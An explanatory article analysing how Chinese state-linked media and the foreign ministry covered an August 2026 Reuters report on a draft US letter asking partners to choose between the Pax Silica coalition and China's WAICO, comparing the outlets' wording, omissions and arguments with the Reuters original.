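# How Chinese and Russian media covered the leaked US letter telling partners to choose sides in AI (August 2026)

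## What did the draft letter say, and which two groups did it set against each other?

In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department that would tell partner countries they could not belong to both an American and a Chinese grouping on artificial intelligence (AI). The American grouping is Pax Silica, a coalition of governments that cooperate on supply chains for the minerals, energy, computer chips and data centres behind AI. The Chinese one is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries had agreed to found in Shanghai the month before. Chinese outlets described the American push as coercive and bound to fail, while Russian outlets wrote of an ultimatum and a cold war over AI. All of them relied on one Reuters story with a few quoted sentences, and both groupings were less than a year old.

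### The Reuters report

Michael Martina's report from Washington on 14 August, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), drew on the draft letter, which Reuters had reviewed, and on a US official who asked for anonymity because internal discussions were continuing. The letter was meant for the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, a short text on AI policy that the United States and its partners had signed in June.

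Martina quoted three sentences and a shorter phrase from the draft. The best-known sentence is "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." In the second, the drafters called signing the Pax Silica Declaration, the coalition's founding text, "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". In the third, they wrote that a country cannot sign the declaration and also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations "conflict with our own". In the shorter phrase, they urged governments to "choose deliberately" on AI.

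The official said the purpose was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". The official added that it was hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative that advanced "a competing vision for AI".

Some of the strongest language in the story is Martina's own. "Pick sides" comes from the headline and opening sentence, as does the warning that Washington will exclude countries that also join the Chinese framework. The quoted parts of the draft are milder. They state that the two memberships are incompatible, but they set no deadline and do not specify what would happen to a government that kept both. The warning of exclusion may well be a fair summary of the whole letter, or of what the official said, but readers cannot check this from the quotations alone.

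The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when Washington meant to send it or whether officials might change it first. The State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". China's embassy in Washington responded with a general objection to politicising technology.

The draft doesn't name China either. It is safe to infer that "duplicative initiatives" means WAICO, since the official spoke of an initiative "designed by China". Martina also reported alarm in Washington over Kazakhstan, the only country then known to have joined both groups.

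Martina gave several reasons for the American concern. Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, had gained quickly on the closed systems of American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. President Xi Jinping had promoted this technology when he launched WAICO in July, although Beijing was also considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. China also held near-monopolies over some critical minerals and had used them to retaliate in the tariff war with the Trump administration.

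Most readers learned of the draft from outlets that reprinted or summarised the Reuters report, sometimes without its caveats. The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition* (2026) reprinted the Reuters text on 16 August with the caveats intact. A day earlier, *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026), on the technology site The Next Web, had repeated that Reuters could not establish a sending date. But the same article later described the 35 signatories as "now receiving the letter". Even this fairly careful summary treated an unsent draft as sent within a day of the Reuters report's publication.

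### Pax Silica

The name Pax Silica joins the Latin word for peace to silica, the raw material of silicon chips. The Australian government's copy of the founding text, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is dated 12 December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington technology policy think tank, lists seven countries that signed at the launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories.

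The *Pax Silica Declaration* is less than two pages long and states intentions, using the verbs "encourage", "seek", "endeavor" and "intend". The signatories want to cooperate at every stage of AI production, from mineral refining to the most advanced models, and to reduce "excessive dependencies". They object to overcapacity and to dumping, which is selling abroad at unfairly low prices. American and European officials often make both complaints about China, but the Declaration does not name it. The text also has no rule on which other bodies a signatory may join. The closest passage is about working together to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". A US official could argue that joining a Chinese-led AI body goes against the spirit of that passage, but the signatories did not agree in writing to stay out of such bodies.

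Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs and the coalition's chief architect, has been more open about China than the Declaration is. He told Politico that by aligning their policies the partners could "basically block China's Belt and Road Initiative", Beijing's programme of infrastructure building abroad. Gizmodo quoted the remark in its coverage of the December summit. The rivalry was therefore there from the beginning, and the draft letter added a demand on the partners themselves.

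That demand fits poorly with how Helberg described the coalition in June. In an interview for IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026), Helberg called it "very flexible" and "a two-way street" between Washington and the other members. Helberg's examples were $50 million in aid for Panama to introduce an AI logistics platform, a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University, and an industrial zone in the Philippines. The draft that Reuters had seven weeks later treated membership as a commitment that ruled out other commitments.

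*The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean's broadly favourable assessment for the think tank ORF America, reports critics' objections that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Stanciuc thought the letter was meant to address the first objection. That is plausible, though a letter cannot by itself turn a declaration of intent into a binding agreement. But Washington can withhold benefits, such as the one Martina mentioned, access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects.

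### The 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement

Several outlets confused the coalition's membership with the letter's list of addressees. The AI Opportunity Statement, formally titled the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is a separate document. Governments signed it around the second Pax Silica summit, which the State Department hosted in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the number of signatories at 35 "countries and regions" in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026).

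The statement has three priorities. Its signatories favour regulation that encourages innovation and investment. They plan to cooperate on energy, minerals, skills and semiconductors, and to explore jointly exporting "our AI stack" (the full set of chips, networks, models and applications that an AI service needs). They also want private capital to move more easily across borders, and they endorse work on both open and closed models. This text does not mention China either, and it sets no limit on joining other initiatives. Martina called the agreement symbolic.

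Bahrain shows the difference between the two lists. Its ambassador signed the statement in June, but the kingdom had not yet formally joined Pax Silica, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The same article gives Pax Silica 35 members, but that is the number of signatories to the statement.

Even accurate counts of the coalition's members vary slightly. Helberg gave 24 in June, ITIF gave 25 in August, and Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The totals probably differ mainly in how they treat members that are not states or are not universally recognised as states. At least nine of the 35 addressees had never signed the Pax Silica Declaration, whichever count is used.

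The draft is odd because its central sentences, as Reuters quoted them, concern what signing the Declaration commits a country to, yet a quarter or more of the intended readers had not signed it. For Bahrain, the letter could only be a warning about the terms of joining later, while for existing members such as Japan or Kazakhstan it would change the terms of their membership. "35 countries must choose" is therefore accurate as a count of addressees, but they would not all have to give up the same thing.

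### WAICO

China proposed the organisation in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. For a year, no country formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that in June 2026 officials in Beijing were still preparing the launch and welcomed "all parties" to take part. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Among them were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian states.

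China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. Zhaslan Madiyev, the deputy prime minister responsible for AI, signed for Kazakhstan. He had also signed the American statement in Washington, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*.

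The ministry's account gives only general principles. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists more concrete functions: harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work with one another, and supporting open-source development. The notice comes from a communications body of post-Soviet states, six of which joined WAICO.

The figure of 29 was already out of date when Reuters reported the draft letter. Eight more governments had signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reproduces the official notice. These signatures brought the total to at least 37, slightly more than are on the State Department's list.

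On paper, Pax Silica and WAICO duplicate each other very little. Pax Silica is a political declaration about who supplies minerals, chips and computing power, and about keeping those supplies out of the wrong hands. WAICO is a formal organisation, founded by an agreement between states, and its declared business is governance, standards and wider access to AI. The overlap is clearest in the AI Opportunity Statement, which also covers regulation, open models and AI exports. A government choosing whose models to run and whose technical standards to adopt could find that the two favour different choices. The official's complaint about a "competing vision" is therefore better supported than the draft's word "duplicative". But competing visions are a matter of degree, and many governments belong to international bodies whose leading members disagree.

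### How to read the coverage: framing

Two journalists can report this draft accurately and still leave their readers with opposite impressions. News researchers call this process framing. *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm*, a 1993 article by the American political communication scholar Robert Entman, gives a widely used definition. To frame is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more prominent in a text, in order to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. A text need not contain all four parts, and a single sentence can contain several. In Entman's example, which suits this case, American news in the "cold war" frame presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned their aggression, and recommended American support for the other side.

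Martina wrote that by pressing countries to choose, the United States "hopes to starve China of resources" in a race to build the most sophisticated AI, which could bring "military or economic dominance".

- **Problem:** a race whose winner may dominate others.
- **Cause:** China's ability to compete, which the sentence ties to resources it can obtain from other countries.
- **Judgement:** mixed. "Dominance" gives the reader a reason to fear a Chinese win, but "starve" is a harsh word for what Washington is doing.
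- **Remedy:** making partner countries choose. Martina attributes this to the United States and does not endorse it.

The sentence cites no source, and the quoted parts of the draft don't mention starving anyone of anything. It is a reporter's explanation of motive, which is reasonable given what Helberg had told Politico about blocking Chinese infrastructure projects.

Another writer could present the same draft with a different problem, cause, judgement and remedy. The problem would be that small states are losing the freedom to deal with both powers, and the cause would be American pressure. The writer would judge that pressure unfair and propose that states ignore the letter and stay in both groups. The writer could do all this without saying anything false about the document. Identifying a frame in a Reuters, Chinese or Russian report does not settle whether its claims are true. For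 instance, the claim that the pressure will fail is a prediction that needs its own evidence.

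## What did Global Times report, and what reasons did its experts give?

Global Times is a Chinese tabloid that comments on world affairs from a nationalist standpoint. It belongs to People's Daily Press, which publishes the Communist Party's official newspaper, People's Daily. The Chinese edition, Huanqiu Shibao, began in 1993, and the English edition followed in 2009 as part of a government campaign to compete with foreign media. Both editions reported on the draft letter within three days of the Reuters story. Their reports shared a reporter and an expert but gave rather different accounts.

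Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, but its articles are not official statements. Its former editor Hu Xijin said that it prints what officials think but do not say in public. Some observers think it reflects the views of hardliners in the leadership, while others consider it a poor guide to policy and prefer People's Daily. The paper has also published false stories, and in 2016 China's internet regulator criticised it for fabricating news, including news about the United States. Its quotations are therefore worth checking against the original, and in this case they are accurate.

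### What the English edition took from Reuters

Global Times published its English report, *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), in its business section on Sunday 16 August. The only source it cited on the letter was Reuters. Seven paragraphs near the top retell the Reuters story, some of it word for word. They include every phrase Reuters quoted from the draft, along with the main caveats that the draft was undated and that officials might still change it. Global Times was more careful about these caveats than The Next Web.

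Global Times follows Reuters less closely in its opening sentence, which says the United States "is reportedly pressuring" dozens of countries. Reuters had written only that Washington was preparing a message to them.

The South African site TechCentral carried the full Reuters text, so readers can see what Qi and Yin left out of their part on the letter. They omitted the official's longer remark about "trusted partners", which was the closest the story came to an American argument, and the investment opportunities open to Pax Silica members. They also left out China's use of critical minerals as a weapon in the tariff war and its possible limits on foreign access to leading Chinese models, both of which were awkward for Beijing.

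All of these omissions except Kazakhstan's make the American position look worse or the Chinese one look better. The paper's experts said most countries want to work with both powers, and Kazakhstan, as a member of both groups, was the best available example of one that did.

The sentence describing Pax Silica changed more than the rest. In the Reuters text, which is the same in TechCentral and The Jerusalem Post, Pax Silica is an initiative "aimed at securing supply chains for AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals". Qi and Yin wrote that it "focuses on consolidating Western dominance" over the same three things. Their sentence looks like a rewrite of the Reuters one with a new purpose, since the list of goods and the remark that Washington launched the initiative last year are almost unchanged. Qi and Yin also left out Reuters' mention of the "fierce technology rivalry with Beijing".

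The Reuters wording about securing a supply chain implies that the problem is American vulnerability, since somebody might cut the chain, while "dominance" implies that the problem is American power. Qi and Yin attributed their next sentence, on the number of members, to Reuters, so a quick reader could easily assume that their description of the coalition's purpose also came from Reuters.

The new wording is not very accurate. Japan, South Korea and Kazakhstan are "Western" only in a loose political sense. The coalition also can't consolidate dominance over critical minerals, because its members don't have that dominance. China holds near-monopolies over some of these minerals. But "securing" is a flattering word too, because it sounds purely defensive. Later in its article, Reuters reported that the agreement was meant to push partners towards export controls, which restrict what companies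 may sell abroad and so withhold technology from other countries. Qi and Yin could have made a stronger criticism by quoting this passage.

### Who judged the American plan

The report mixes the paper's own judgements with those of two named experts and of unnamed groups such as "Chinese observers" and "industry analysts", and it is not always clear whose judgement is being given. The headline attributes to "experts" the view that the push is a futile gamble. The first paragraph states the same view as fact, saying the push is "doomed to fail". In the rest of the report, Li Yong is the only person who expresses this view.

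Li is an executive council member of the China Society for WTO Studies. The other expert, Hu Qimu, is a deputy secretary-general of the Digital-Real Economies Integration Forum 50, which focuses on bringing digital technology into the rest of the economy. Their titles suggest relevant knowledge of trade and industrial policy, but not of how AI models are built.

Reuters quoted no outside experts, so Qi and Yin did add analysis, but both oppose the American plan. No expert in this part of the report defends the plan or suggests that it might work, and the only American explanation is the anonymous official's "you can't have it both ways".

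### Li Yong's case against the letter

Li first argues that the United States is anxious about competition from fast-improving Chinese open-source models and therefore uses supply-chain rules as a weapon to hold China back. The first part of this argument is well supported. Reuters reported the rapid gains of Chinese models, and some former American officials have the same worry. In June, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quoted Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, who expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to the leading American ones, "at least on the margin".

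Anxiety about Chinese models is probably part of the explanation, but it isn't the only plausible motive. The US government has just seen China use minerals in a tariff war, so it has a reason to want other suppliers, however good Chinese models are. Global Times readers could not weigh that possibility, because the passage on minerals was among those Qi and Yin left out.

Li also describes Chinese AI as a "global public good". Open-weight models fit this description fairly well, since anyone can download them and one person's use doesn't limit anyone else's. The limits Beijing was considering would weaken the claim, because people abroad would keep the models they had already downloaded but might not get the next ones.

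Li says Washington wants to divide the AI world "by drawing a digital curtain to split the global market in two". The image recalls the Iron Curtain, the Cold War frontier between the Soviet bloc and the West. In support, Li claims that the United States wants to cut China off from critical resources and hardware. Martina had written much the same at Reuters, saying that Washington hoped to "starve China of resources".

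The quoted parts of the draft concern membership of two organisations, which falls well short of splitting the market. A government could stay out of WAICO and still let its companies buy Chinese chips and run Chinese models. For the market to split, members of Pax Silica would also have to align their purchases and technical standards with Washington's. The AI Opportunity Statement includes a step in this direction, a plan to export an American-led package of AI technology, but it does not require anyone to buy that package or refuse a Chinese one.

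Li's third argument is that the American initiatives "may create two separate sets of AI standards", along with separate applications and political camps, and that this split would harm the whole world. With two sets of standards, a company that wanted to sell the same AI product in both camps would have to adapt and test it twice, and a small country might find that tools bought from one side did not work with equipment from the other.

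Li blames Washington alone. Two weeks later a commentary in the Chinese business press, Caixin Global's *The asymmetric fracture of global AI* (2026), predicted a similar duplication of chips, standards and infrastructure but argued that "the push comes from both directions", with Washington turning a supply-chain coalition into a "loyalty test" and Beijing building up WAICO as a permanent body. Caixin Global's explanation is more convincing, because WAICO's planned functions include harmonising technical standards. But Li has a point about exclusivity, since Chinese officials had invited "all parties" to take part in WAICO, whereas the American draft made membership of WAICO incompatible with membership of the coalition.

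Li's prediction of failure can be set out as follows. The third step is implicit in the report.

1. No country wants a semiconductor industry whose rules the United States alone dictates.
2. AI needs a multipolar world, meaning one with several centres of power, in which countries can make their own choices.
3. The American demand takes this freedom away.
4. The demand is therefore "doomed to be a futile geopolitical gamble".

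The first premise is so extreme that it is easy to accept, since hardly any government would want another country to dictate everything. But governments often accept terms they dislike when they get enough in return, and Li doesn't discuss what Pax Silica offers or what governments would lose by leaving WAICO. A close American ally that never meant to join WAICO would lose very little by doing what the letter asks. The conclusion would follow only if most of the 35 governments valued their freedom to join both groups more than they valued American investment and technology, and Li gives no evidence about what any of them prefers. Only later events can show whether the push failed.

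The warning about two rival camps is also in some tension with the prediction that nearly every country will ignore Washington, since the camps can form only if a good many countries go along with the demand. Li could reply that the United States might divide the market and still fail to slow China down, but does not make that argument explicitly in the quoted remarks. A Global Times commentary published the next day, and reprinted by People's Daily Online as *Washington's AI split strategy is already dead on arrival* (2026), expressed even more certainty that the policy would fail.

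### Hu Qimu on costs, and the Apple example

Hu's argument is more modest and more economic. Hu says the American approach would be risky and hard to carry out, and would raise supply-chain costs considerably. Hu also claims that the two economies complement each other. The United States invests heavily in algorithms, but algorithms earn money only when businesses use them, and China's vast manufacturing sector has many places to do so. Hu's reasoning implies that American AI companies could lose from a separation.

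It is reasonable to think that AI has to prove valuable in ordinary industries, but Hu would also need to show that Chinese factories are hard to replace as customers. Japan and South Korea are large manufacturing countries, and both belong to Pax Silica. American companies could sell to them and others, though perhaps for less revenue than if they could also sell to China. Hu's reasoning supports the conclusion that separation is expensive for the United States, but it doesn't show that the expense is too high for a government that sees AI as a matter of national security.

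Qi and Yin say that Washington's unilateral moves have put major American companies "in a bind". Their only concrete example in this part of the report is Apple, with details taken from the Wall Street Journal. Companies building AI data centres had bought so much computer memory that it was in short supply and prices had soared. Apple was testing memory chips from two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and Yangtze Memory Technologies, possibly for devices sold in China. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the Trump administration did not want Apple to buy Chinese memory. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, would not confirm the tests but said "we have to look at all options".

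The example concerns one company's purchases of parts, not the organisations that 35 governments may join, so it has no direct bearing on the draft letter. On the facts given, demand from data centres caused the shortage, and American policy only discouraged one way out of it. Qi and Yin also give no reason for the administration's objection, so a reader cannot judge whether the objection justified the difficulty it caused the company.

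Still, this is decent evidence for Hu's point about costs, and stronger than any the report gives for Li's prediction. A company that has to avoid Chinese suppliers has fewer sellers to choose from and will probably pay more when a part is scarce. Qi and Yin also kept the details that limit the story, including Khan's refusal to confirm it and the possible restriction to the Chinese market.

### China's offer of 5,000 training places

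Under the heading "Inclusive path", Qi and Yin then contrast the "unilateral" American approach with Chinese initiatives for openness and shared development. They describe WAICO by its official aims, although they had earlier described Pax Silica by a purpose that its critics ascribe to it rather than by its founders' stated aims, such as reliable supply chains.

They also gave the outdated count of 29 WAICO signatories. A higher figure would have helped their argument, so they seem to have reused material from July.

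The same is true of the main Chinese offer in the report, 5,000 places for people from developing countries in AI training and seminars over the next five years. President Xi Jinping announced it on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Yicai's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). Xi also promised centres for cooperation on AI applications with regional bodies such as the African Union and the League of Arab States. A month after the speech, Global Times printed almost the same sentence about the 5,000 places as an account of the speech on the website of Renmin University of China (2026), but without attributing the offer to Xi.

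Qi and Yin placed the pledge after the letter, which made it look like China's answer to American pressure. Xi made the pledge in a speech a month before the leak, so it cannot have been a response to the leak. The pledge is still relevant to a government deciding between the two groups, because many poorer countries lack and want training. In the same speech, Xi linked help for the Global South to the danger of a "new historical injustice" in AI.

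However, 1,000 places a year is a small number, fewer than ten for each country if China shared them equally among more than a hundred developing countries. The contrast between Chinese generosity and American demands also depends partly on whether readers are told that Washington had made its own offers, such as the aid for Panama and the investment opportunities for members.

Training programmes can also serve the country that pays for them. Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* reported contrasting views among academics on how WAICO might extend Beijing's influence, much as the Belt and Road Initiative had. It also reported a warning that WAICO might intensify the rivalry with Pax Silica. A country could learn useful skills from Chinese instructors and then be more inclined to buy Chinese systems. The offer could still be sincere, and American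 aid can work the same way.

### The Chinese edition: bullying and self-reliance

Qi Xijia and another reporter, Tang Ya, wrote the report for the Chinese edition, Huanqiu Shibao, which published it on 17 August. The news site ifeng republished it two days later, below a state television item on the foreign ministry's response (王 and 申, 2026, *外交部：中方坚决反对在人工智能问题上搞选边站队、阵营对抗*).

The version for Chinese readers has the more nationalist headline, in which experts find the American plan full of "technological bullying" (科技霸凌), but its body is in some ways closer to Reuters than the English edition was. Tang and Qi describe Pax Silica neutrally, as an initiative to build a supply chain that runs from minerals and energy to chips, AI infrastructure and logistics, and they don't use the phrase "Western dominance". They report that the State Department declined to comment, and they quote the Chinese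 embassy. They also attribute the sentence about starving China of resources to Reuters, whereas the English edition had only Li's similar claim. They translate "starve" more mildly as "cut off" (切断) and omit the remark that advanced AI could bring military or economic dominance.

Elsewhere Tang and Qi made the language harsher, writing that the American side "threatened" (威胁) countries with exclusion where Reuters had used "warning". The English edition had used "claiming", which is weaker than either. Neither edition mentioned Kazakhstan.

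Tang and Qi attribute the charge of bullying to the Chinese experts they interviewed, without saying which of them used the word. The argument is that Washington first drew more than 20 economies into Pax Silica and is now forcing countries to pick a side. The complaint has some merit, since a ban on joint membership would change the terms after countries had signed. Whether that amounts to bullying depends on the penalty, and exclusion from a non-binding coalition is fairly mild unless a country is counting on the investment that comes with membership.

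Only the Chinese edition cites Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry's research institute. Zhou describes Pax Silica as the core US framework, focused on security controls and barriers in supply chains. The AI Opportunity Statement presents the same framework more attractively and extends it with what Zhou calls a "soft narrative". Together, Zhou says, the two documents create a circle of "trusted partners" around American AI technology, and Washington is now preparing to make those partners choose sides.

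Zhou's reading explains the oddest thing about the draft, which is that it described the duties of Pax Silica members to some governments that had never joined. If American officials saw the statement's signatories as an outer tier of Pax Silica, it made sense to write to all of them. Axios had reported in June that the 35 countries signed the statement "as part of Pax Silica", and the American official quoted by Reuters also used the phrase "trusted partners". But Zhou's account fits American intentions better than it fits the texts, because a government such as Bahrain's did not accept the coalition's security aims by signing the statement.

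Zhou also calls the forced choice "very irrational" because AI is a new field and no country, including China and the United States, can balance its development and safety alone. That premise is plausible, since the risks of AI cross borders. It is an argument against stopping rival countries from working together on safety, but the parts of the draft that Reuters quoted did not forbid such cooperation, and countries in opposing alliances have often made agreements about shared dangers. Zhou's objection would be stronger if countries ended up making such agreements through WAICO.

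Both editions quote Hu Qimu. In the Chinese one, Hu again says that separation would be difficult and costly, and adds that Washington would struggle to win over its allies. Hu also argues that if separate AI markets do emerge, a blockade would push China to build an AI industry that depends less on American and European technology, and that the United States and its multinational companies would lose in the long run.

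Hu stressed in the English article that the two economies need each other, and in the Chinese one that China could come to need the West less. The two claims are compatible if they describe successive stages. American companies would lose Chinese customers at first, and by the time Washington changed its mind, those customers would have Chinese suppliers. The difference in emphasis suits the two audiences, since foreigners hear about the benefits of trade and Chinese readers about their country's resilience. But this is only one pair of articles, and the editors may have picked different parts of the same interview.

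The Apple story would have helped Hu's argument more in the Chinese edition, but it does not appear there. Apple probably would not have tested memory from CXMT and Yangtze Memory Technologies unless it thought their chips might be good enough to use, so the tests are slight evidence that Chinese companies can replace foreign suppliers of at least one important component. But an AI industry needs other components too, and Hu does not say how long China would take to replace foreign suppliers of those.

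## How did the foreign ministry and other Chinese outlets present the letter?

The Chinese diplomats who commented on the letter said much less than the experts in Global Times. They did not predict whether the American plan would work and, as reported, did not name the United States. The fuller arguments appeared in three newspaper pieces: an editorial in China Daily on 16 August, a Global Times commentary that People's Daily Online carried on 17 August, and a column in Science and Technology Daily on 20 August.

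### The embassy's statement and the China Daily editorial

China's embassy in Washington replied to Reuters, so its response first appeared in the Reuters story. In the updated version printed by the Taipei Times (2026), the embassy says that China opposes politicising trade and technology issues. A spokesperson added, "Such actions will only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests."

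The embassy had been much sharper in April, when the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about alleged theft of AI technology by Chinese companies. The embassy called those allegations "groundless" and "deliberate attacks on China's development", according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. The difference makes sense, because in April the embassy was defending Chinese companies against a specific accusation, while the August draft made no accusations and didn't name China.

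China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper aimed mainly at foreign readers, reused the embassy's statement on 16 August and made it slightly stronger. *Washington should stop creating division by coercing other nations to take sides* (2026) changed the embassy's general objection to "firm opposition to the US politicizing trade and technology issues".

The editorial mainly accuses Washington of a "zero-sum" mindset, the belief that one side can gain only what the other loses. China Daily sums up this mindset as "if the US cannot lead, it seeks to block others from making headway". This is an odd description of August 2026, when American companies still had the strongest models. It would be fairer to say that Washington wants to stop others from catching up.

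China Daily repeated Reuters' point about denying China resources but left out the concern about military advantage, which Reuters had also given as a reason for the American push. Competition for military advantage is zero-sum because two countries can't both have it over each other, although both can benefit from better medical software. Without that context, China Daily's readers learned that Washington wants to hold China back but not what Washington fears.

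China Daily also defends "the right of countries to independently choose their cooperation partners". Few governments would reject that principle, but Washington is also choosing its partners when it decides whom to admit to Pax Silica. A country that Washington excluded could still join WAICO and use Chinese models. Whether the draft is coercive depends on how much a country would lose by being excluded, which China Daily doesn't discuss.

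The editorial's third argument is that the United States would harm itself. Companies improve a technology by selling it, learning from how customers use it, and reinvesting the revenue. China Daily argues that fragmented supply chains would disrupt this cycle and leave the United States in a "predicament of closed-door development". Hu Qimu made a similar point about costs in Global Times. But the quoted parts of the draft don't tell American companies to leave any market, so the cycle would suffer only if Washington went further.

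China Daily lists critical minerals among the fields in which the United States has pressed others to take sides. It doesn't mention China's own use of these minerals in the tariff war, which Martina had reported.

### Why a commentator called the policy "dead on arrival"

China Daily said that the American plan was wrong and harmful. The unnamed writer of the Global Times commentary, as carried by People's Daily Online, went further and argued that it could not work. The writer never mentions a draft or a letter, only a policy that is already "dead". The argument runs roughly as follows:

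1. AI depends on chips, data and open-source code from many countries, so breaking up this network raises costs and slows innovation for everyone.
2. The United States would lose the world's largest market for AI applications and its richest source of feedback data.
3. A country that abandoned China would become less efficient as a manufacturing hub, and a country that abandoned the United States would lose the most advanced computing power.
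4. The most rational choice for any country is therefore "hedging", which means keeping ties with both powers so that a break with either does less damage.
5. Because the policy asks every country to act against its own interests, countries will dilute it, get around it or obey it "only in words".

The third step undermines the fourth, because if the United States controls the most advanced computing power, it can make hedging less attractive by withholding access.

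Suppose a government values membership of Pax Silica at *a* and membership of WAICO at *w*, and thinks Washington would expel it from Pax Silica with probability *p* if it belonged to both. Keeping both memberships is then worth *a* + *w* − *pa* on average, while keeping only Pax Silica is worth *a*, so hedging is better only if *w* is greater than *pa*. A government that valued Pax Silica three times as highly as WAICO would do better to leave WAICO if it thought the chance of expulsion was more than one in three.

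The writer assumes that hedging wins for "any nation", which is too strong. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* does find that Southeast Asian countries are generally hedging, but it also cites a 2026 survey in which 76.8% of respondents in the Philippines would pick the United States over China if they had to choose. For a government whose public has that preference, siding with Washington may be rational.

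The prediction that countries will obey "only in words" is more convincing. A government could stay out of WAICO but keep buying Chinese models and sending its officials to Chinese training courses. Washington would get what the letter asked for without depriving China of resources.

In the second half of the commentary, the writer predicts that governments will learn from the pressure that they can't rely on technology dominated by one power, because that power can turn it into a political weapon at any moment. The writer also expects them to look for other suppliers and China to invest more in its own technology, which will speed up the growth of a "parallel system" led by China, while the American alliance ends up as a "self-enclosed island".

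The writer could have supported this with a recent example. In June the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to restrict two of its leading models to US nationals, and later lifted the order. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) treats the episode as proof that Washington can cut off foreign users whenever it wants. A government that had built public services on those models would have good reason to want a second supplier, but a Chinese one would carry a similar risk, given the limits Beijing was considering. The commentary also says that Europe's pursuit of digital sovereignty favours the parallel system, although European governments that want to depend less on foreign technology may well want to depend less on Chinese technology too.

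Instead, the writer uses two precedents. One is China's Tiangong space station, which the commentary presents as a result of China's exclusion from the International Space Station. Exclusion probably did make an independent station more important to China, but Chinese leaders had approved a programme with a space station as its final stage in 1992, six years before the first part of the International Space Station reached orbit. A country can also run a space station by itself, whereas the AI ecosystem the writer describes needs companies and governments elsewhere to adopt it.

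The writer's other precedent is the American bans on chip exports. The writer says these helped China's own graphics processors, which companies use to train and run AI, to flourish, along with chips based on RISC-V, an open processor design standard. Cai Cuihong, a specialist in American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, had discussed the same effect two days before the leak in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Cai agreed that the chip restrictions had failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier. But on whether more pressure would make Chinese AI stronger, Cai said "a forcing effect is possible, but it is not automatic".

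Cai expected higher costs in the short term, more domestic substitutes in the medium term, and a real jump in capability only after a long process, if at all. If Chinese companies merely duplicated one another's work or made inferior substitutes, the pressure could "entrench the technology gap". Cai explains how restrictions work much better than the commentary does, because Cai identifies what would have to go right. Cai's view also shows that not all Chinese experts share the commentary's confidence.

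The two halves of the commentary don't fit together well. In the first, the split fails because countries refuse to pay for it, but in the second, a separate system grows up "outside the blockade walls", which requires considerable separation. If most governments quietly ignored Washington, there would hardly be a blockade, and China would have less reason to build a rival system. Li Yong's argument in Global Times had the same problem.

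The writer could reply that the threat alone is enough, since a government may want insurance against American pressure even if Washington never follows through. That would support part of the argument, but not the claim that American companies will run short of money "as markets shrink", since their markets would shrink only if Washington's policy took effect. The writer also says at the start that fragmentation slows innovation for everyone, but then describes the parallel system as if building it would not slow innovation in China.

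### What Lin Jian said

The foreign ministry commented on 19 August, when a reporter asked about the letter at its regular press conference. Xinhua, the state news agency, published a short bulletin that afternoon and a longer report that evening. According to the longer report, the reporter summarised the draft and the anonymous US official's explanation of it, then asked for China's comment.

The spokesman, Lin Jian, replied that AI was the shared achievement of humanity and that countries had the right to choose partners according to their own circumstances and development needs. He said China firmly opposed "choosing sides" and "bloc confrontation" on AI. He hoped all parties would give up zero-sum thinking, respect every country's digital sovereignty, and work together on a fair system of global AI governance.

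"Choosing sides" (选边站队) literally means picking a side and standing in its ranks. "Bloc confrontation" (阵营对抗) describes what would follow if many countries did so. By using these phrases to criticise a type of behaviour, Lin could object to the American plan without naming the United States.

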